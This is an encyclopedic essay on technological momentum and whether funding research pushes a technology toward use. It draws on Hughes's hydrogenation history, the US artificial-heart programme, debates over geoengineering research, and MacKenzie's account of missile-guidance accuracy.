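# Technological momentum: whether research on a technology creates pressure to deploy it

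## What technological momentum and research constituencies are

Technological momentum is the tendency of a technical system to become harder to change as it accumulates people, money, skills and equipment. The American historian Thomas Hughes introduced the idea in 1969, in an article on the German chemical industry, and revised it over the next twenty-five years. Historians use it mostly to explain why established systems, such as electricity grids and car manufacture, are hard to redirect. It also matters to funders of research on risky technologies, who have to ask whether their money will make those technologies more or less likely to be used.

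Research on a technology could plausibly increase or reduce the pressure to deploy it. A research programme creates a research constituency, made up of the researchers, institutions, contractors and political backers whose jobs, standing or income depend on the work continuing. They may come to push for the technology to be used. Research can also give the funder a reason to stop by producing a disqualifying finding, a result showing that the technology is too harmful or too ineffective to use.

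Whether research creates pressure to deploy a technology may depend on how far the work has gone. Chemists who make a few grams of a new fuel in a steel vessel are doing research. Development turns that result into something people could use, for instance by building and testing a pilot plant. Deployment puts the technology into use or makes it ready for use, so a missile in its silo is deployed even if nobody has fired it. A funder who pays only for the chemistry may still worry about the missile. That worry makes sense only if something carries the work from one stage to the next, and momentum is one candidate.

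### What carries momentum

Hughes borrowed the term "momentum" from physics and kept the comparison for decades. According to Shields's reconstruction of Hughes's 1983 book *Networks of Power*, in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems* (2007), a system has mass (its machines and structures), velocity (its rate of growth) and direction (its goals). The comparison is loose, since a system's momentum has no unit of measurement. In his 1994 essay "Technological Momentum", Hughes declined to give a formal definition and worked through examples instead. His list of the things that make a system resist change is more useful than the comparison itself.

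Much of a technology's momentum comes from trained people, since an engineer who has spent a career on one kind of system has skills that would earn less elsewhere. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* also points to the factories that make specialised machines and parts, and to the investors and banks with large sums invested in the physical works. Hughes added government agencies, professional societies and engineering schools, all of which shape the system and adapt to it. Rules contribute too, because regulators tend to write them around existing equipment.

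In the 1994 essay, Hughes emphasized large structures. He compared the dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to a magnetic field because, once built, it attracted plans and projects that suited it. Seven years earlier, in "The Evolution of Large Technological Systems", he had attributed a system's mass above all to "the organizations and people committed by various interests". The course notes in Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts* reproduce this line.

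Dams and committed people hold a system in place in different ways. A dam makes some later choices cheap and others expensive, so even a planner with no personal stake may sensibly go on using it. A research constituency can argue, publish, brief ministers and play down bad news, even before anyone has built anything. Someone who wants decisions to follow evidence only needs to worry about pressure from the constituency, though the two kinds of pressure are hard to tell apart from outside.

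### Between determinism and social construction

Hughes was arguing with two other schools, technological determinism and social constructivism. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) describes technological determinism as the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. Social constructivism holds that society shapes technology, because several workable designs usually exist and the interests of the groups involved settle which one survives. Hughes cites the early bicycle, which was built in different designs because sports riders, tourists, older men and women each posed different problems.

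Hughes's best evidence against determinism came from London. Early in the twentieth century Chicago had a single consolidated electricity system, while greater London had 65 utilities supplying current at ten frequencies. Hughes traced the difference to Parliament, which since 1882 had regulated electricity supply to protect the authority of parishes, vestries and counties. He found nothing wrong with British physics, engineering courses or power-station design. Local governments could not regulate or buy out a grid that extended beyond their borders, so London had no such grid.

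Hughes proposed momentum to combine what was right in social constructivism, which holds that society shapes technology, and technological determinism, which holds that technology shapes society. He argued that constructivism describes the early years of a technology well, and that determinism becomes a fair approximation as the system matures. His 1994 example was EBASCO, an American holding company for electric utilities, which adapted to its surroundings at first and later changed them.

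Hughes's account of momentum has two implications for a funder. First, research comes early, so by his reasoning it is the stage when momentum should be weakest and outsiders can steer most easily. Second, momentum favors established technologies. Mature systems seldom adopt radical inventions, and Hughes notes that the American inventor Elmer Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to drop a product line in which it had invested heavily. A new technology therefore has to contend with the momentum of whatever it would replace, which may keep it out of use regardless of what its researchers want.

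### Hydrogenation in Germany, 1898 to 1933

The 1969 article "Technological Momentum in History" is about a firm that learned the difficult process of hydrogenation and then looked for more uses for it. Hydrogenation is the addition of hydrogen to another substance. The firm did this at high pressure and temperature, with a catalyst to speed the reaction.

Fritz Haber worked out how to synthesise ammonia, the raw material for fertiliser and, in wartime, for explosives, from hydrogen and nitrogen in the laboratory. Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF then developed the process for industrial production. Between 1909 and 1912, BASF's chemists tested 2,500 substances as catalysts in about 6,500 experiments (Stranges, 1984, *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*). The first plant opened at Oppau on 9 September 1913 and a second at Leuna in April 1917. Before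 the First World War ended, the two could make 620 tonnes of ammonia a day.

After the war, BASF still had the plant and the people from its ammonia work. According to Krammer's *Fueling the Third Reich* (1978), that work had taught German industry how to make hydrogen cheaply from coal, run a factory at high pressure and use catalysts. Hughes thought that the engineers' creativity, the firm's stake in its plant and the managers' sense of ownership over the process together led to a drive both to produce and to create. The company extended its high-pressure work to methanol, which it made from carbon monoxide and hydrogen, and then to petrol from coal.

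The petrol process came from Friedrich Bergius, not BASF. He started work on it in 1912–13 and had a promising result, a laboratory and later a pilot plant with 150 employees, but no large industrial works behind him. By 1920 his company had spent all its capital, and he had to raise money by selling a share of the foreign rights to a division of Royal Dutch Shell. His case is a useful control because it shows research by itself generating very little momentum. The process advanced when it reached a firm that already owned high-pressure plant. In May 1925 BASF paid 2.85 million marks for a controlling interest in the company that held the foreign rights, and that December BASF merged with seven other firms to form I.G. Farben.

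Bosch then made petrol from coal his cause and, Stranges reports, pushed it through despite considerable opposition from his own executive directors, who objected to the cost. The first commercial plant went up at Leuna in April 1927. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *The Meeting of Defendants Buetefisch and Gattineau with Hitler in November 1932* includes an extract from Farben's anniversary history of the works, which describes Bosch and his colleague Carl Krauch shortening every deadline they could while the supervisory board and the Weimar government slowed the work. The history dates from the Nazi years and flatters its heroes. Even so, it fits poorly with the idea that an impersonal force drove the company, since it shows two men doing most of the pushing.

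The petrol was unprofitable, and the Depression then ruined the market. Stranges puts the cost at 190 marks a tonne, more than double the price of imported petrol. Output reached 70,000 tonnes a year by late 1929, which disappointed the firm's executives, and 100,000 by 1931. Stranges gives Leuna's capacity that year as 300,000 tonnes. Both figures may be right, because a witness in the trial record held by the Mazal Library remembered telling a Nazi official that the plant had to stop at 100,000 tonnes for financial reasons.

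At the trial of Farben's directors after the war, the prosecutor put the firm's losses on hydrogenation up to this point at more than 300 million reichsmarks, about half its nominal capital, according to the record of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. The defendant Heinrich Bütefisch replied that roughly half of that sum was experimental expense, which had produced patents and experience of equal value. By either account, most of the money was a sunk cost that no later decision could recover. Farben kept the plant open and looked for a government that would guarantee the price.

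According to Krammer, Farben opened talks with the Schleicher government, which immediately preceded Hitler's. Bütefisch and a colleague had also visited Hitler in 1932, when the Nazi press was attacking the synthetic petrol programme, and were promised that the attacks would stop. Farben signed an agreement with the new regime on 14 December 1933. Krammer dates the agreement to 1934, but the Nuernberg Military Tribunal gives the exact day and cites the documents. The state guaranteed both price and sales, for ten years by Krammer's account, and Farben agreed to raise output to 350,000 tonnes a year. By 1944 Germany had twelve hydrogenation plants, which made over three million tonnes of fuel a year and supplied most of the fuel its armed forces used.

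Hughes wanted to add a cause that historians had overlooked, not to refute the charge that Farben's directors had conspired with the Nazis, which the tribunal rejected. He concluded that the technology "hung heavily upon the corporation that developed it" and so contributed to the decision to cooperate. The case supports little more than that, since the regime wanted fuel and wanted to save foreign currency, and so had its own reasons to make an offer. Hayes, in *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch*, calls the 1969 article path-breaking but holds that his own later account supersedes it. In Hayes's account, Bosch opposed the Nazis and still laid the groundwork for their use of the industry. That is arguably a better illustration of momentum than anything in Hughes, since the plant served a purpose that its chief promoter rejected.

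Britain offers a comparison that Hughes did not draw. Imperial Chemical Industries took up the same process with government backing for the research, and in October 1935 it completed a plant at Billingham that made 100,000 tonnes of petrol a year. So industry could move from making ammonia to making synthetic petrol without a dictatorship. The company gave up coal hydrogenation in 1958 because it was uneconomic.

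### How momentum breaks

Hughes moved steadily away from suggesting that technological momentum is unstoppable. By 1987 he insisted that even old and consolidated systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum". He ended his 1994 essay by arguing that momentum can be resisted in technology, as it can in physics.

His examples of broken or deflected momentum are mostly shocks. He thought only an event on the scale of the Great Depression could have checked EBASCO. Petrol shortages, and public demands for better mileage and cleaner exhausts, changed the design of American cars. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 set back nuclear power. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 sidetracked the crewed space programme.

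In all of these cases the technology was already in use when the setback came, so none shows a sponsor stopping before deployment because researchers found a fault. The lack of such cases is weak evidence of how often this happens, because Hughes studied large systems, and a system cancelled at the research stage never becomes large. Shields adds that Hughes applied momentum to a full historical narrative only twice, for hydrogenation and for electric power. Finding out how research affects later decisions requires studying programmes that were abandoned as well as those that grew.

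### Inevitable, or only harder to stop

People who cite momentum as an argument against a research programme may be making the strong claim that research makes deployment inevitable, or the weaker claim that it makes the decision about deployment less responsive to evidence. They can shift from the weaker claim to the stronger one without noticing, and their critics can refute the stronger one and mistakenly think they have refuted both.

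Suppose a board with nothing invested in a process would drop it once it cost 1.5 times as much as the alternative. With 300 million marks spent and a town full of employees, the same board would keep the process until it cost three times as much. Use is not inevitable, since a bad enough result would still end the programme. But a cost between those two thresholds would no longer be enough to end it.

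One line of research that never reached use is enough to refute the strong claim, and the early history of coal hydrogenation includes one. The French chemist Marcelin Berthelot first turned coal into liquid hydrocarbons in 1869, but his method needed twenty times the coal's weight in a costly acid, and Stranges judges that it had no potential industrial value. Industry began making petrol from coal decades later, by a different method. The German story does not support the strong claim either. Farben's own historian asked readers to imagine that the slump had caught the Leuna plant half-built and that the firm had dropped the project. He thought this could have happened if Bosch had not hurried.

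The weak claim fits the case better. Farben knew that its petrol cost twice the market price, yet it sought a guarantee instead of trying to end the project. But continuing may have been the firm's best option from 1933, since the plant was already built and the state was willing to cover the price. Establishing the weak claim would require showing that programmes with large and small constituencies responded differently to similar faults, or that decision-makers disregarded a fault they privately acknowledged.

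Even if the weak claim is true, it doesn't settle the funder's question, because a programme can make its sponsors slower to act on bad news and also produce far more bad news than they would otherwise have had. Three views differ mainly on which effect is larger. The philosophers Dale Jamieson and James Andow, writing about research on cooling the planet, have developed the view that funded research builds a lobby for use, so caution has to start with the research itself. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie concluded from the history of missile guidance that momentum lasts only as long as particular people keep supplying it, so people can also stop it. The third view is that research more often turns people away from a bad technology than towards it, because close study reveals its faults.

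## The view that funded research builds a lobby for use

Later versions of this view draw on Dale Jamieson's 1996 paper *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change*, which asks whether geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming) could be justified. To be justified, a project would have to be feasible, have reliably predictable consequences, leave the world better off than the alternatives would, and not seriously violate any important ethical principle. Jamieson thought no proposal met those conditions, so nobody should attempt geoengineering yet, but whether to research it was a harder question.

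Jamieson granted that the case for research in almost any field looks obvious, because knowing more is better than knowing less, peer review weeds out the worst ideas, and research provides options in an emergency. But money spent on geoengineering research can't also go towards preventing warming. He thought a worse danger was that researching the technology would lead people to develop it when they shouldn't. In many cases, he wrote, people move from research to development without reflection.

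One of Jamieson's two explanations is a cultural imperative to do whatever can be done, which makes anyone who opposes a technology look like a Luddite. He offered little evidence for this, and his remark that technologies seem to develop a life of their own comes close to the determinism that Hughes had rejected.

The other explanation is the research constituency, an interest group whose researchers are also the experts decision-makers rely on. A minister who doubts a steel company's plea for tariffs can ask an economist with no stake in steel, but one who doubts a new technology may find that nearly everyone who understands it is working on it. Jamieson added that these experts often encourage high hopes for the technology, and that people tend to explore its social and ethical problems only after they have committed themselves to it.

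He still supported research because he thought geoengineering might one day be the lesser of two evils, though he called his enthusiasm lukewarm. He made his support conditional on ethical review of the whole programme, including the early decisions about what to study and how much to spend.

### The artificial heart

Jamieson called the interest-group effect well documented in medical technology and cited one work, his own 1988 chapter on the artificial heart. The American artificial heart programme is a good test of this effect because researchers asked for it, ran it and advised on it.

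In 1963 prominent researchers told Congress that they could develop an artificial heart if they had more money, according to the Institute of Medicine's *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart Program*. The same year the surgeon Michael DeBakey suggested that the National Heart Institute make the device a priority, and its advisory council recommended doing so. The National Library of Medicine's *Directing the Artificial Heart Program at NIH, 1972-1974* recounts that many people saw it as essentially an engineering problem, like space flight. In 1964 an advisory group that included leading investigators in the field urged the institute to move faster, and Congress provided $581,000 to start.

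The sceptics included James Shannon, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the heart institute's parent body. He wrote in 1966 that totally replacing the heart was not yet feasible and that concentrating money on it would hold back other ways of reducing deaths from heart disease. The programme continued, although Shannon persuaded Congress the next year that it could run on less than the $10 million a year it was getting.

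In 1982 the surgeon William DeVries implanted a Jarvik-7 artificial heart in Barney Clark, who lived for 112 days. Four more patients received one over the next three years. In 1985 a working group of the heart institute urged NIH to resume funding for a permanent, fully implantable heart, and around the start of 1988 the institute awarded four research groups five-year contracts worth $5.6 million each.

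That May the institute's director, Claude Lenfant, announced that he would stop the funding in the autumn. He wanted to spend the money on the left ventricular assist device, a pump that helps a failing heart without replacing it, which he thought was nearly ready for human trials. DeVries and his colleagues had just published the medical histories of his four implant patients. Lenfant said that those articles had influenced his decision, as had reports of complications in people who stayed on the Jarvik-7 for more than a few weeks.

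The decision was reversed after about two months. The contractors heard of it at a conference in Reno and began planning how to overturn it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lobbying Blitz Seen Behind Restoring of Funds for Artificial Heart Research*. They took advice from a Boston law firm, contacted members of Congress from every state affected, and flew to Washington to see senators and their staff. Don Olsen, who led the work at the University of Utah, said that before this he "didn't have the slightest idea how government worked."

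They also went to the institute's scientific advisory council, which passed a resolution calling the research feasible, clinically important and timely. One council member, the transplant surgeon O. H. Frazier, belonged to a contracting group. Jamieson worried about this kind of overlap, in which an interested party sits among the official experts.

Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah then summoned Lenfant to his office. Senate staff drafted an amendment that would have made every NIH institute honour existing contracts before awarding new grants, and Edward Kennedy, who chaired the committee responsible for NIH, backed the campaign. According to Hatch, Lenfant telephoned the day before a second meeting and offered to restore the money if the senators dropped the amendment. Hatch had no qualms about it, telling the Los Angeles Times that when Congress sets up and funds a programme, "we don't expect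 them to second-guess the whole thing."

The episode is strong evidence that a research constituency can quickly overturn a funder's decision. The contracts were only months old, and the contractors had little experience of politics. But they rescued a research programme, which is not the same as getting a device into general use. Implanting an experimental heart in a patient still required permission from the Food and Drug Administration. It is also not clear that Lenfant was right. His critics argued that assist devices and replacement hearts treat different conditions and that both deserved support.

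The lobby's power also had limits. The restored contracts had funding until September 1993, according to the Institute of Medicine's *History and Methods of This Evaluation*. That year NIH declined to renew Utah's contract and chose three other institutions, even though Hatch was still a senator for the state. NIH had spent an estimated $20 million there over two decades. Deseret News' *Loss of funds cuts heart out of U program* (1993) covered the loss.

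An earlier episode also fits poorly with a simple account of momentum. In 1973 a panel drawn mainly from outside biomedical research advised strongly against powering an artificial heart with nuclear energy, and the Atomic Energy Commission stopped funding that work. The contrast with the group of insiders who had urged more speed is suggestive, though two panels can't establish much.

The programme continued, and a later expert panel advised NHLBI, the heart institute, to keep funding two total artificial hearts through clinical trials. Yet as of December 2023 only two total artificial hearts were on sale, both for temporary use by patients awaiting a transplant, according to LIMSWiki's *Artificial heart*. The constituency kept the research going for decades but did not bring the permanent heart into ordinary medical use.

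### How a research programme might lead to deployment

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner added two mechanisms that don't depend on a campaign in Washington. He observed that "people like to justify their sunk costs" and that starting a project usually creates institutions whose mission is to promote it. *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments* (Andow 2023) quotes both remarks. The point about sunk costs applies beyond researchers, since the official who approved the budget may also want to see something come of it.

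The legal scholar Albert Lin argued in *The Missing Pieces of Geoengineering Research Governance* (2016) that regulators would miss the risk of research creating pressure for deployment if they assessed experiments one at a time. His example was SPICE, a British project that planned to spray 150 litres of water from a tethered balloon. The field test carried almost no physical risk, but the organisers cancelled it after opponents objected that several of the researchers had applied for a patent on the mechanism and that the test signalled a growing commitment to deployment.

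Lin's often-quoted warning that even safe research could create a "scientific lobbying constituency" summarises a report by the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative, a partnership that includes the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Lin also notes that David Keith, a leading advocate of field experiments, calls institutional lock-in a "strong argument" against even low-risk tests. So people close to the research take the concern seriously. But SPICE is weak evidence for momentum, because the opposition won.

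The political theorist Catriona McKinnon has given the fullest account of lock-in. As McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in*, defines it, a society is locked in to a technology when it keeps the technology because leaving would be expensive, and not because the technology is good. She describes four kinds of feedback that could carry solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, from research to deployment:

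- Economies of scale: once a programme has paid its start-up costs, rivals find it harder to get money, even if their ideas are better.
- Learning effects: the researchers who started first keep improving their method, which weakens the case for funding anyone else.
- Adaptive expectations: people get used to a programme and come to treat it as normal.
- Co-ordination effects: each country's research gives other countries a reason to speed up their own, as in the nuclear arms race.

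Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, finds that states and companies working on geoengineering increasingly seem to be seeking a strategic advantage.

McKinnon's most important point is that a full test of particles in the stratosphere would at some stage become deployment, because it would mean releasing them at a scale that affects the whole planet. A drug company, by contrast, can test a compound on a few hundred people and then stop. Stopping the releases could also be dangerous. If the particles had been masking decades of warming, temperatures would rise quickly, a risk known as termination shock. Few other technologies combine these two features, which make it less safe to assume that somebody could stop later.

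The account offers less evidence that any of this is under way. McKinnon adapted her categories from work on how technologies become entrenched in the economy, where the feedbacks are clearest once people are using the product. She says that whether the conditions for lock-in are building up is an empirical question and far from settled. Her evidence is that assessments of geoengineering have considered too narrow a range of options. She doesn't support a moratorium, but she wants governments to be able to restrict or shut down a programme if signs of lock-in appear.

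Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, criticizes writers for lumping together very different causes of the slide from research to deployment, and sorts them into five types. Research can lead to deployment by making a technology cheaper and better while sunk costs bias judgement, by making it seem normal and legitimate, by shifting power, by starting hype, or by advancing development in small steps. Tang treats the slippery slope as a process and lock-in as its possible end state, and considers some deliberate lock-in preferable to feedback that nobody controls.

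Only some of the routes in this typology require anyone to press for deployment, so the lobby theory does not cover them all. If research cut the price of stratospheric particles by nine-tenths, a government might decide to use them without being lobbied, and that might be a sensible response to a better product. Rising interest in a technology is therefore not enough to show that a lobby caused it. Tang says that the five slopes are possible, though they may seem unlikely at present and none is guaranteed.

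### Four interests and one company

Jamieson wrote mostly about researchers who want their work to continue. Jane Long and Dane Scott looked at a wider set of motives in *Vested Interests and Geoengineering Research*, a 2013 article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. They named four: fortune, fear, fame and fanaticism.

Their example of a financial motive comes from California, which used to require that soil contaminated by leaking petrol tanks be dug up. Researchers found that bacteria in the soil would eventually consume the petrol, but companies that made money from digging up the soil fought a change in the rules. A contractor paid to cool the planet would have a similar reason to want the cooling to continue.

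Long and Scott use "fear" mainly to mean the fear of losing face or funding. An institution that studied only geoengineering would need it to remain a live option, so managers might overstate the benefits and discourage staff from reporting problems. An institution with a broader remit could drop one approach and work on another. Fame matters because scientists want prizes and publications, and may lose perspective about their own ideas. Fanatics hold an ideology too rigidly to weigh evidence, and Long and Scott criticise those on both sides. Some free-market enthusiasts might embrace geoengineering as a way to avoid regulating emissions, while some environmental groups want to ban all research on it. Vested interests can block a useful technology as well as push a harmful one, but Jamieson gives little attention to the first possibility.

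Fortune was mostly a hypothetical motive in solar geoengineering when Long and Scott were writing, but it no longer is. Three Israeli physicists founded Stardust Solutions in March 2023 to develop reflective particles for the stratosphere and the means to disperse and monitor them. By September 2026 the company had raised $75 million (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Most of that came from a $60 million round in 2025 led by Lowercarbon Capital, a climate investment firm. The other backers include Exor, the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family, and Matt Cohler, a former Facebook executive.

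Stardust wants governments as customers. It has hired a Washington lobbying firm, Holland & Knight, while it seeks a regulatory framework and possible federal contracts. The company says it is pursuing research and development, not deployment, and its goal is to make the technology "a safe and practical option". In October 2026, the Daily Tribune's *Chilling effect* still described the technology as untested.

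Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £56.8 million to find out whether approaches to cooling the climate could ever be feasible, safe and governable, and a negative finding would be a perfectly good result. For Stardust's investors, the same finding could wipe out most of their stake. The company would not necessarily hide a disqualifying finding, but the people best placed to make one would have a strong financial reason to hope they didn't. Their conflict of interest is sharper than that of an academic, who can change subjects.

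A broader constituency is also becoming visible. More than 250 researchers, advocates and funders met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a three-day closed summit on intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research.

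The attendance at the summit could be a sign of momentum, but people may also be turning to geoengineering because the climate problem has grown. The United Nations now accepts that limiting warming to 1.5°C is out of reach, and Joshua Elliott, whose initiative organised the summit, told Heatmap that existing climate policy had failed. If the growing problem is driving interest, the constituency is a result of demand for geoengineering rather than its cause. Both explanations could be true, and conference attendance isn't enough to distinguish them.

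Stardust, which private investors funded, also suggests that a constituency may form even if cautious public funders take Jamieson's argument as a reason to stay out of a field. The people in that constituency may have more to gain from deployment. Long and Scott made a related argument for public funding, which they thought would fill a gap that private money had been filling.

### Does the argument require inevitability?

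In *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Callies sets out two versions of the slippery slope argument so that he can test each premise. He applies them to stratospheric aerosol injection, the type of solar geoengineering that Stardust is developing. Both versions start from the empirical claim that research will lead to deployment and conclude that nobody should do the research. They differ in their moral premise. The modest argument holds that there are serious moral reasons against deployment, while the decisive argument holds that those reasons outweigh everything on the other side.

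Callies accepts that there are serious reasons against deployment, such as harmful side effects and the hubris of trying to manage the climate. He rejects the modest argument because its conclusion doesn't follow. A surgeon has a serious reason not to cut a patient open, but often has a stronger reason to operate. In a warming world, a government could likewise have serious reasons against deployment but stronger reasons for it.

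The decisive argument closes that gap, but Callies thinks neither premise is secure. Research often doesn't lead to deployment. Most drug candidates never reach development, and South Africa dismantled a working nuclear bomb. He agrees that there are decisive moral reasons not to deploy the technology now, when scientists know so little about its effects, but he knows of nobody calling for immediate deployment. To rule out research for good, one would have to show that deployment would be wrong in any possible future, including a much hotter one, and finding that out might itself take more research.

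Callies's criticism succeeds against anyone who thinks that research makes deployment inevitable, but it is less clear who thinks this. The writers who have done most to describe the slope mostly don't draw the conclusion he attacks. Jamieson wrote of technologies moving "inexorably" to deployment, yet he supported research on this one. Lin wants better governance, McKinnon says explicitly that her argument is not for a moratorium, and Long and Scott want public money for the research.

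James Andow's reply starts from that mismatch. He concedes that talk of inevitability is hard to take seriously if it's meant literally, and suggests a more charitable reading. On this reading, critics worry that the process leading to a decision on deployment won't be sensitive enough to whether anyone has dealt with the moral concerns. Supporters of research hope that it will reveal the dangers and that decision-makers will then take them into account, but critics doubt that decision-makers will. This is the weaker claim about momentum, that it makes decisions less responsive to evidence, including moral reasons.

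He then recasts the argument as a precautionary one. Its empirical premise is that a serious, unregulated research programme poses a credible threat of creating this insensitivity, with catastrophic results. Its moral premise is that people should take precautions against credible threats of catastrophe without waiting for certainty. He concludes that nobody should set up a serious research programme unless effective regulation can contain the momentum. Callies's counterexamples don't refute this version, because a threat can be credible even if most research programmes end harmlessly, just as drunk driving is a credible threat even though most drunk drivers get home safely.

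Andow presents this as the version worth arguing about but doesn't claim that it succeeds. He leaves open whether the threat is credible, and he doesn't defend the precautionary principle, which many philosophers dispute. A familiar objection is that the principle can also support doing the research, since refusing to do it carries its own credible threat of catastrophe: a desperate government might deploy something that nobody had studied. McKinnon answers that if research is a precaution at all, it is a better one when somebody can shut it down. That seems right, and it makes the argument a case for placing conditions on research rather than banning it.

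The two readings also call for different evidence. Supporting the claim that research leads to deployment requires knowing how often it does. The decisive argument also requires an overall moral judgement about deployment in circumstances that nobody can yet describe. The precautionary reading requires less, because McKinnon borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue under which precise probabilities are unnecessary if the possible losses are massive, the mechanism is well understood, and the conditions for it are accumulating.

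Andow uses this difference to criticise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. In 2022 the panel reported "low agreement" on whether research would create a slippery slope to deployment. He argues that this was the wrong question, because experts can disagree about whether something will happen and still agree that the threat is credible.

Even the lower standard requires evidence about the final decision to deploy, and the case is weakest there. The artificial-heart contractors overturned a decision about research money, not deployment. Stronger evidence would be a case in which officials knew a technology had a serious fault and deployed it anyway under pressure from the people who had built it. Jamieson's defenders can fairly reply that solar geoengineering has weaker checks than medicine. When Callies wrote in 2019, no regulatory body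 oversaw solar geoengineering research.

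## The view that momentum is made by people and can be stopped

Unlike the permanent artificial heart, accurate nuclear missiles went into service, after decades of work by laboratories that wanted it to continue. Donald MacKenzie nevertheless concluded from their history that the outcome was never inevitable. He made the argument in a 1987 chapter on missile accuracy and then in the book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), for which he interviewed engineers, military officers and former US Secretaries of Defense.

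MacKenzie found that engineers, laboratories, firms and rival branches of the armed forces did much to shape the development of more accurate missiles, often for everyday reasons such as careers, budgets and jurisdiction. He was arguing against two simpler explanations, that missiles became more accurate because technology naturally improves and that governments chose a nuclear strategy and then ordered weapons to suit it.

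### How a missile finds its target

An inertial guidance system calculates a missile's position without outside signals. Gyroscopes track which way the missile is pointing, and accelerometers measure changes in its speed. A computer adds up the accelerations to get velocity, then adds up the velocities to get position. Errors accumulate because each new position depends on all the earlier measurements. Most of the steering happens in the first few minutes, while the engines burn. The warhead then coasts, and a tiny error in its speed becomes a large miss thousands of kilometres away.

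The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (C), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. If a warhead has to land within a distance R of a missile silo to destroy it, and shots scatter evenly around the target, a working warhead has a chance of 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²) of destroying the silo. With R at 300 metres, that chance is about 2% when C is 1,800 metres, 50% when C is 300 metres and 99.8% when C is 100 metres. Halving the miss distance has roughly the same effect as making the bomb eight times as powerful, because the distance at which a blast can crush a silo grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's yield.

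A planner who only wants to threaten cities, a strategy called countercity targeting, has little use for such accuracy, because a hydrogen bomb will devastate a city even if it lands well off its aiming point. Counterforce targeting, which threatens the other side's weapons and command posts, needs very accurate missiles because many of these targets are in hardened shelters. It is also more likely to start a war in a crisis, since a country that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them first.

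### How Draper won over the sponsors

Joseph John Murphy proposed a self-contained navigation system as early as 1873, and German engineers used gyroscopes to guide the V-2 rocket during the Second World War. After the war, some physicists, of whom George Gamow was the best known, still thought that inertial navigation over long distances was impossible. An accelerometer cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration, so the system has to determine which way is down to subtract gravity. A plumb line swings when an aircraft accelerates, so it cannot reliably show that direction.

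Engineers worked around the problem by making the instruments behave like a pendulum as long as the Earth's radius, which would keep pointing at the Earth's centre however the vehicle moved. The German engineer Max Schuler had already worked out the principle for ships' compasses. But engineers still had to build instruments good enough to use and find someone willing to pay for them.

Charles Stark Draper ran the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which built gyroscopes that floated in fluid to reduce the friction that made them drift. He also had to persuade military sponsors that the critics were wrong and find manufacturers who could make the instruments. Firms posted their own engineers to his laboratory because they could not learn the work from drawings alone. MacKenzie called this combination of technical work and persuasion "heterogeneous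 engineering".

*Inventing Accuracy* argues that the armed forces came to treat inertial navigation as essential only after Draper and others had made it believable. Before then, they needed it only in the sense that they might need anti-gravity. This fits Jamieson's worry about experts who encourage high hopes for their own technology, because the researchers helped create the demand that later paid for their work.

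The ballistic missile had few powerful supporters at first. The Air Force was built around bombers, and early missiles looked too inaccurate to be useful. Their advocates argued that the hydrogen bomb could make up for a wide miss, and they pointed to fears of Soviet missiles. An official committee under the mathematician John von Neumann also helped them. Inertial guidance then had to compete with radio guidance, in which a ground station tracks the missile and sends it corrections. Radio guidance was accurate, but an enemy could attack or jam it. An informal network of Air Force officers and specialists, which insiders called the guidance mafia, pressed for inertial guidance.

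Improvements in accuracy and plans for counterforce then reinforced each other. As missiles improved, planners could seriously consider destroying silos, and their plans gave the Air Force a reason to pay for further improvement, especially once one missile could carry several warheads. Each version of the Minuteman missile was more accurate than the last. The MX, which entered service in the 1980s, could fly about 8,000 kilometres with an expected miss of under 100 metres.

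The core of the MX guidance system was a floating sphere of instruments that was so hard to make that Northrop, the manufacturer, had serious production problems. MacKenzie thought inertial guidance might not get any more accurate after it. In his account, accuracy had kept improving because the Air Force paid for it in order to hit silos and Draper's laboratory kept promising more, and the improvement could have stopped without both.

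### Trajectories as self-fulfilling prophecies

Economists who study innovation noticed that some technologies improve steadily in one direction for decades, and Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter called these patterns natural trajectories. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, objected to the comparison with a moving object. Unlike a stone, which is subject only to physical forces once someone has thrown it, a technology needs people to keep working on it. He agreed that a lasting pattern of technical change has momentum, "but never momentum of its own", and cited Hughes's history of hydrogenation in support.

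He proposed instead that a technological trajectory is a self-fulfilling prophecy. People expect a technology to improve in a certain way, so they invest in that improvement, train for it and design around it, and their efforts then produce it. If enough of them stopped believing in it, they would stop investing.

Supercomputers show how this can work. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast the machines were likely to improve, for example by a factor of ten every five years. The designer of the ETA 10, an American supercomputer, told MacKenzie that he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A microchip expert expected faster chips to provide a fourfold gain, so the designer planned to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once. The forecast also discouraged designers from aiming much higher, because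 they would have run a greater risk of failure and built a machine that few customers could afford.

Missile accuracy followed a similar pattern, although many people did not want it. Some thought accurate missiles were dangerous because they could make a first strike attractive. But they often felt unable to oppose them because they assumed that greater accuracy was inevitable and that no arms control agreement could prevent it. MacKenzie thought their failure to oppose greater accuracy helped make it possible.

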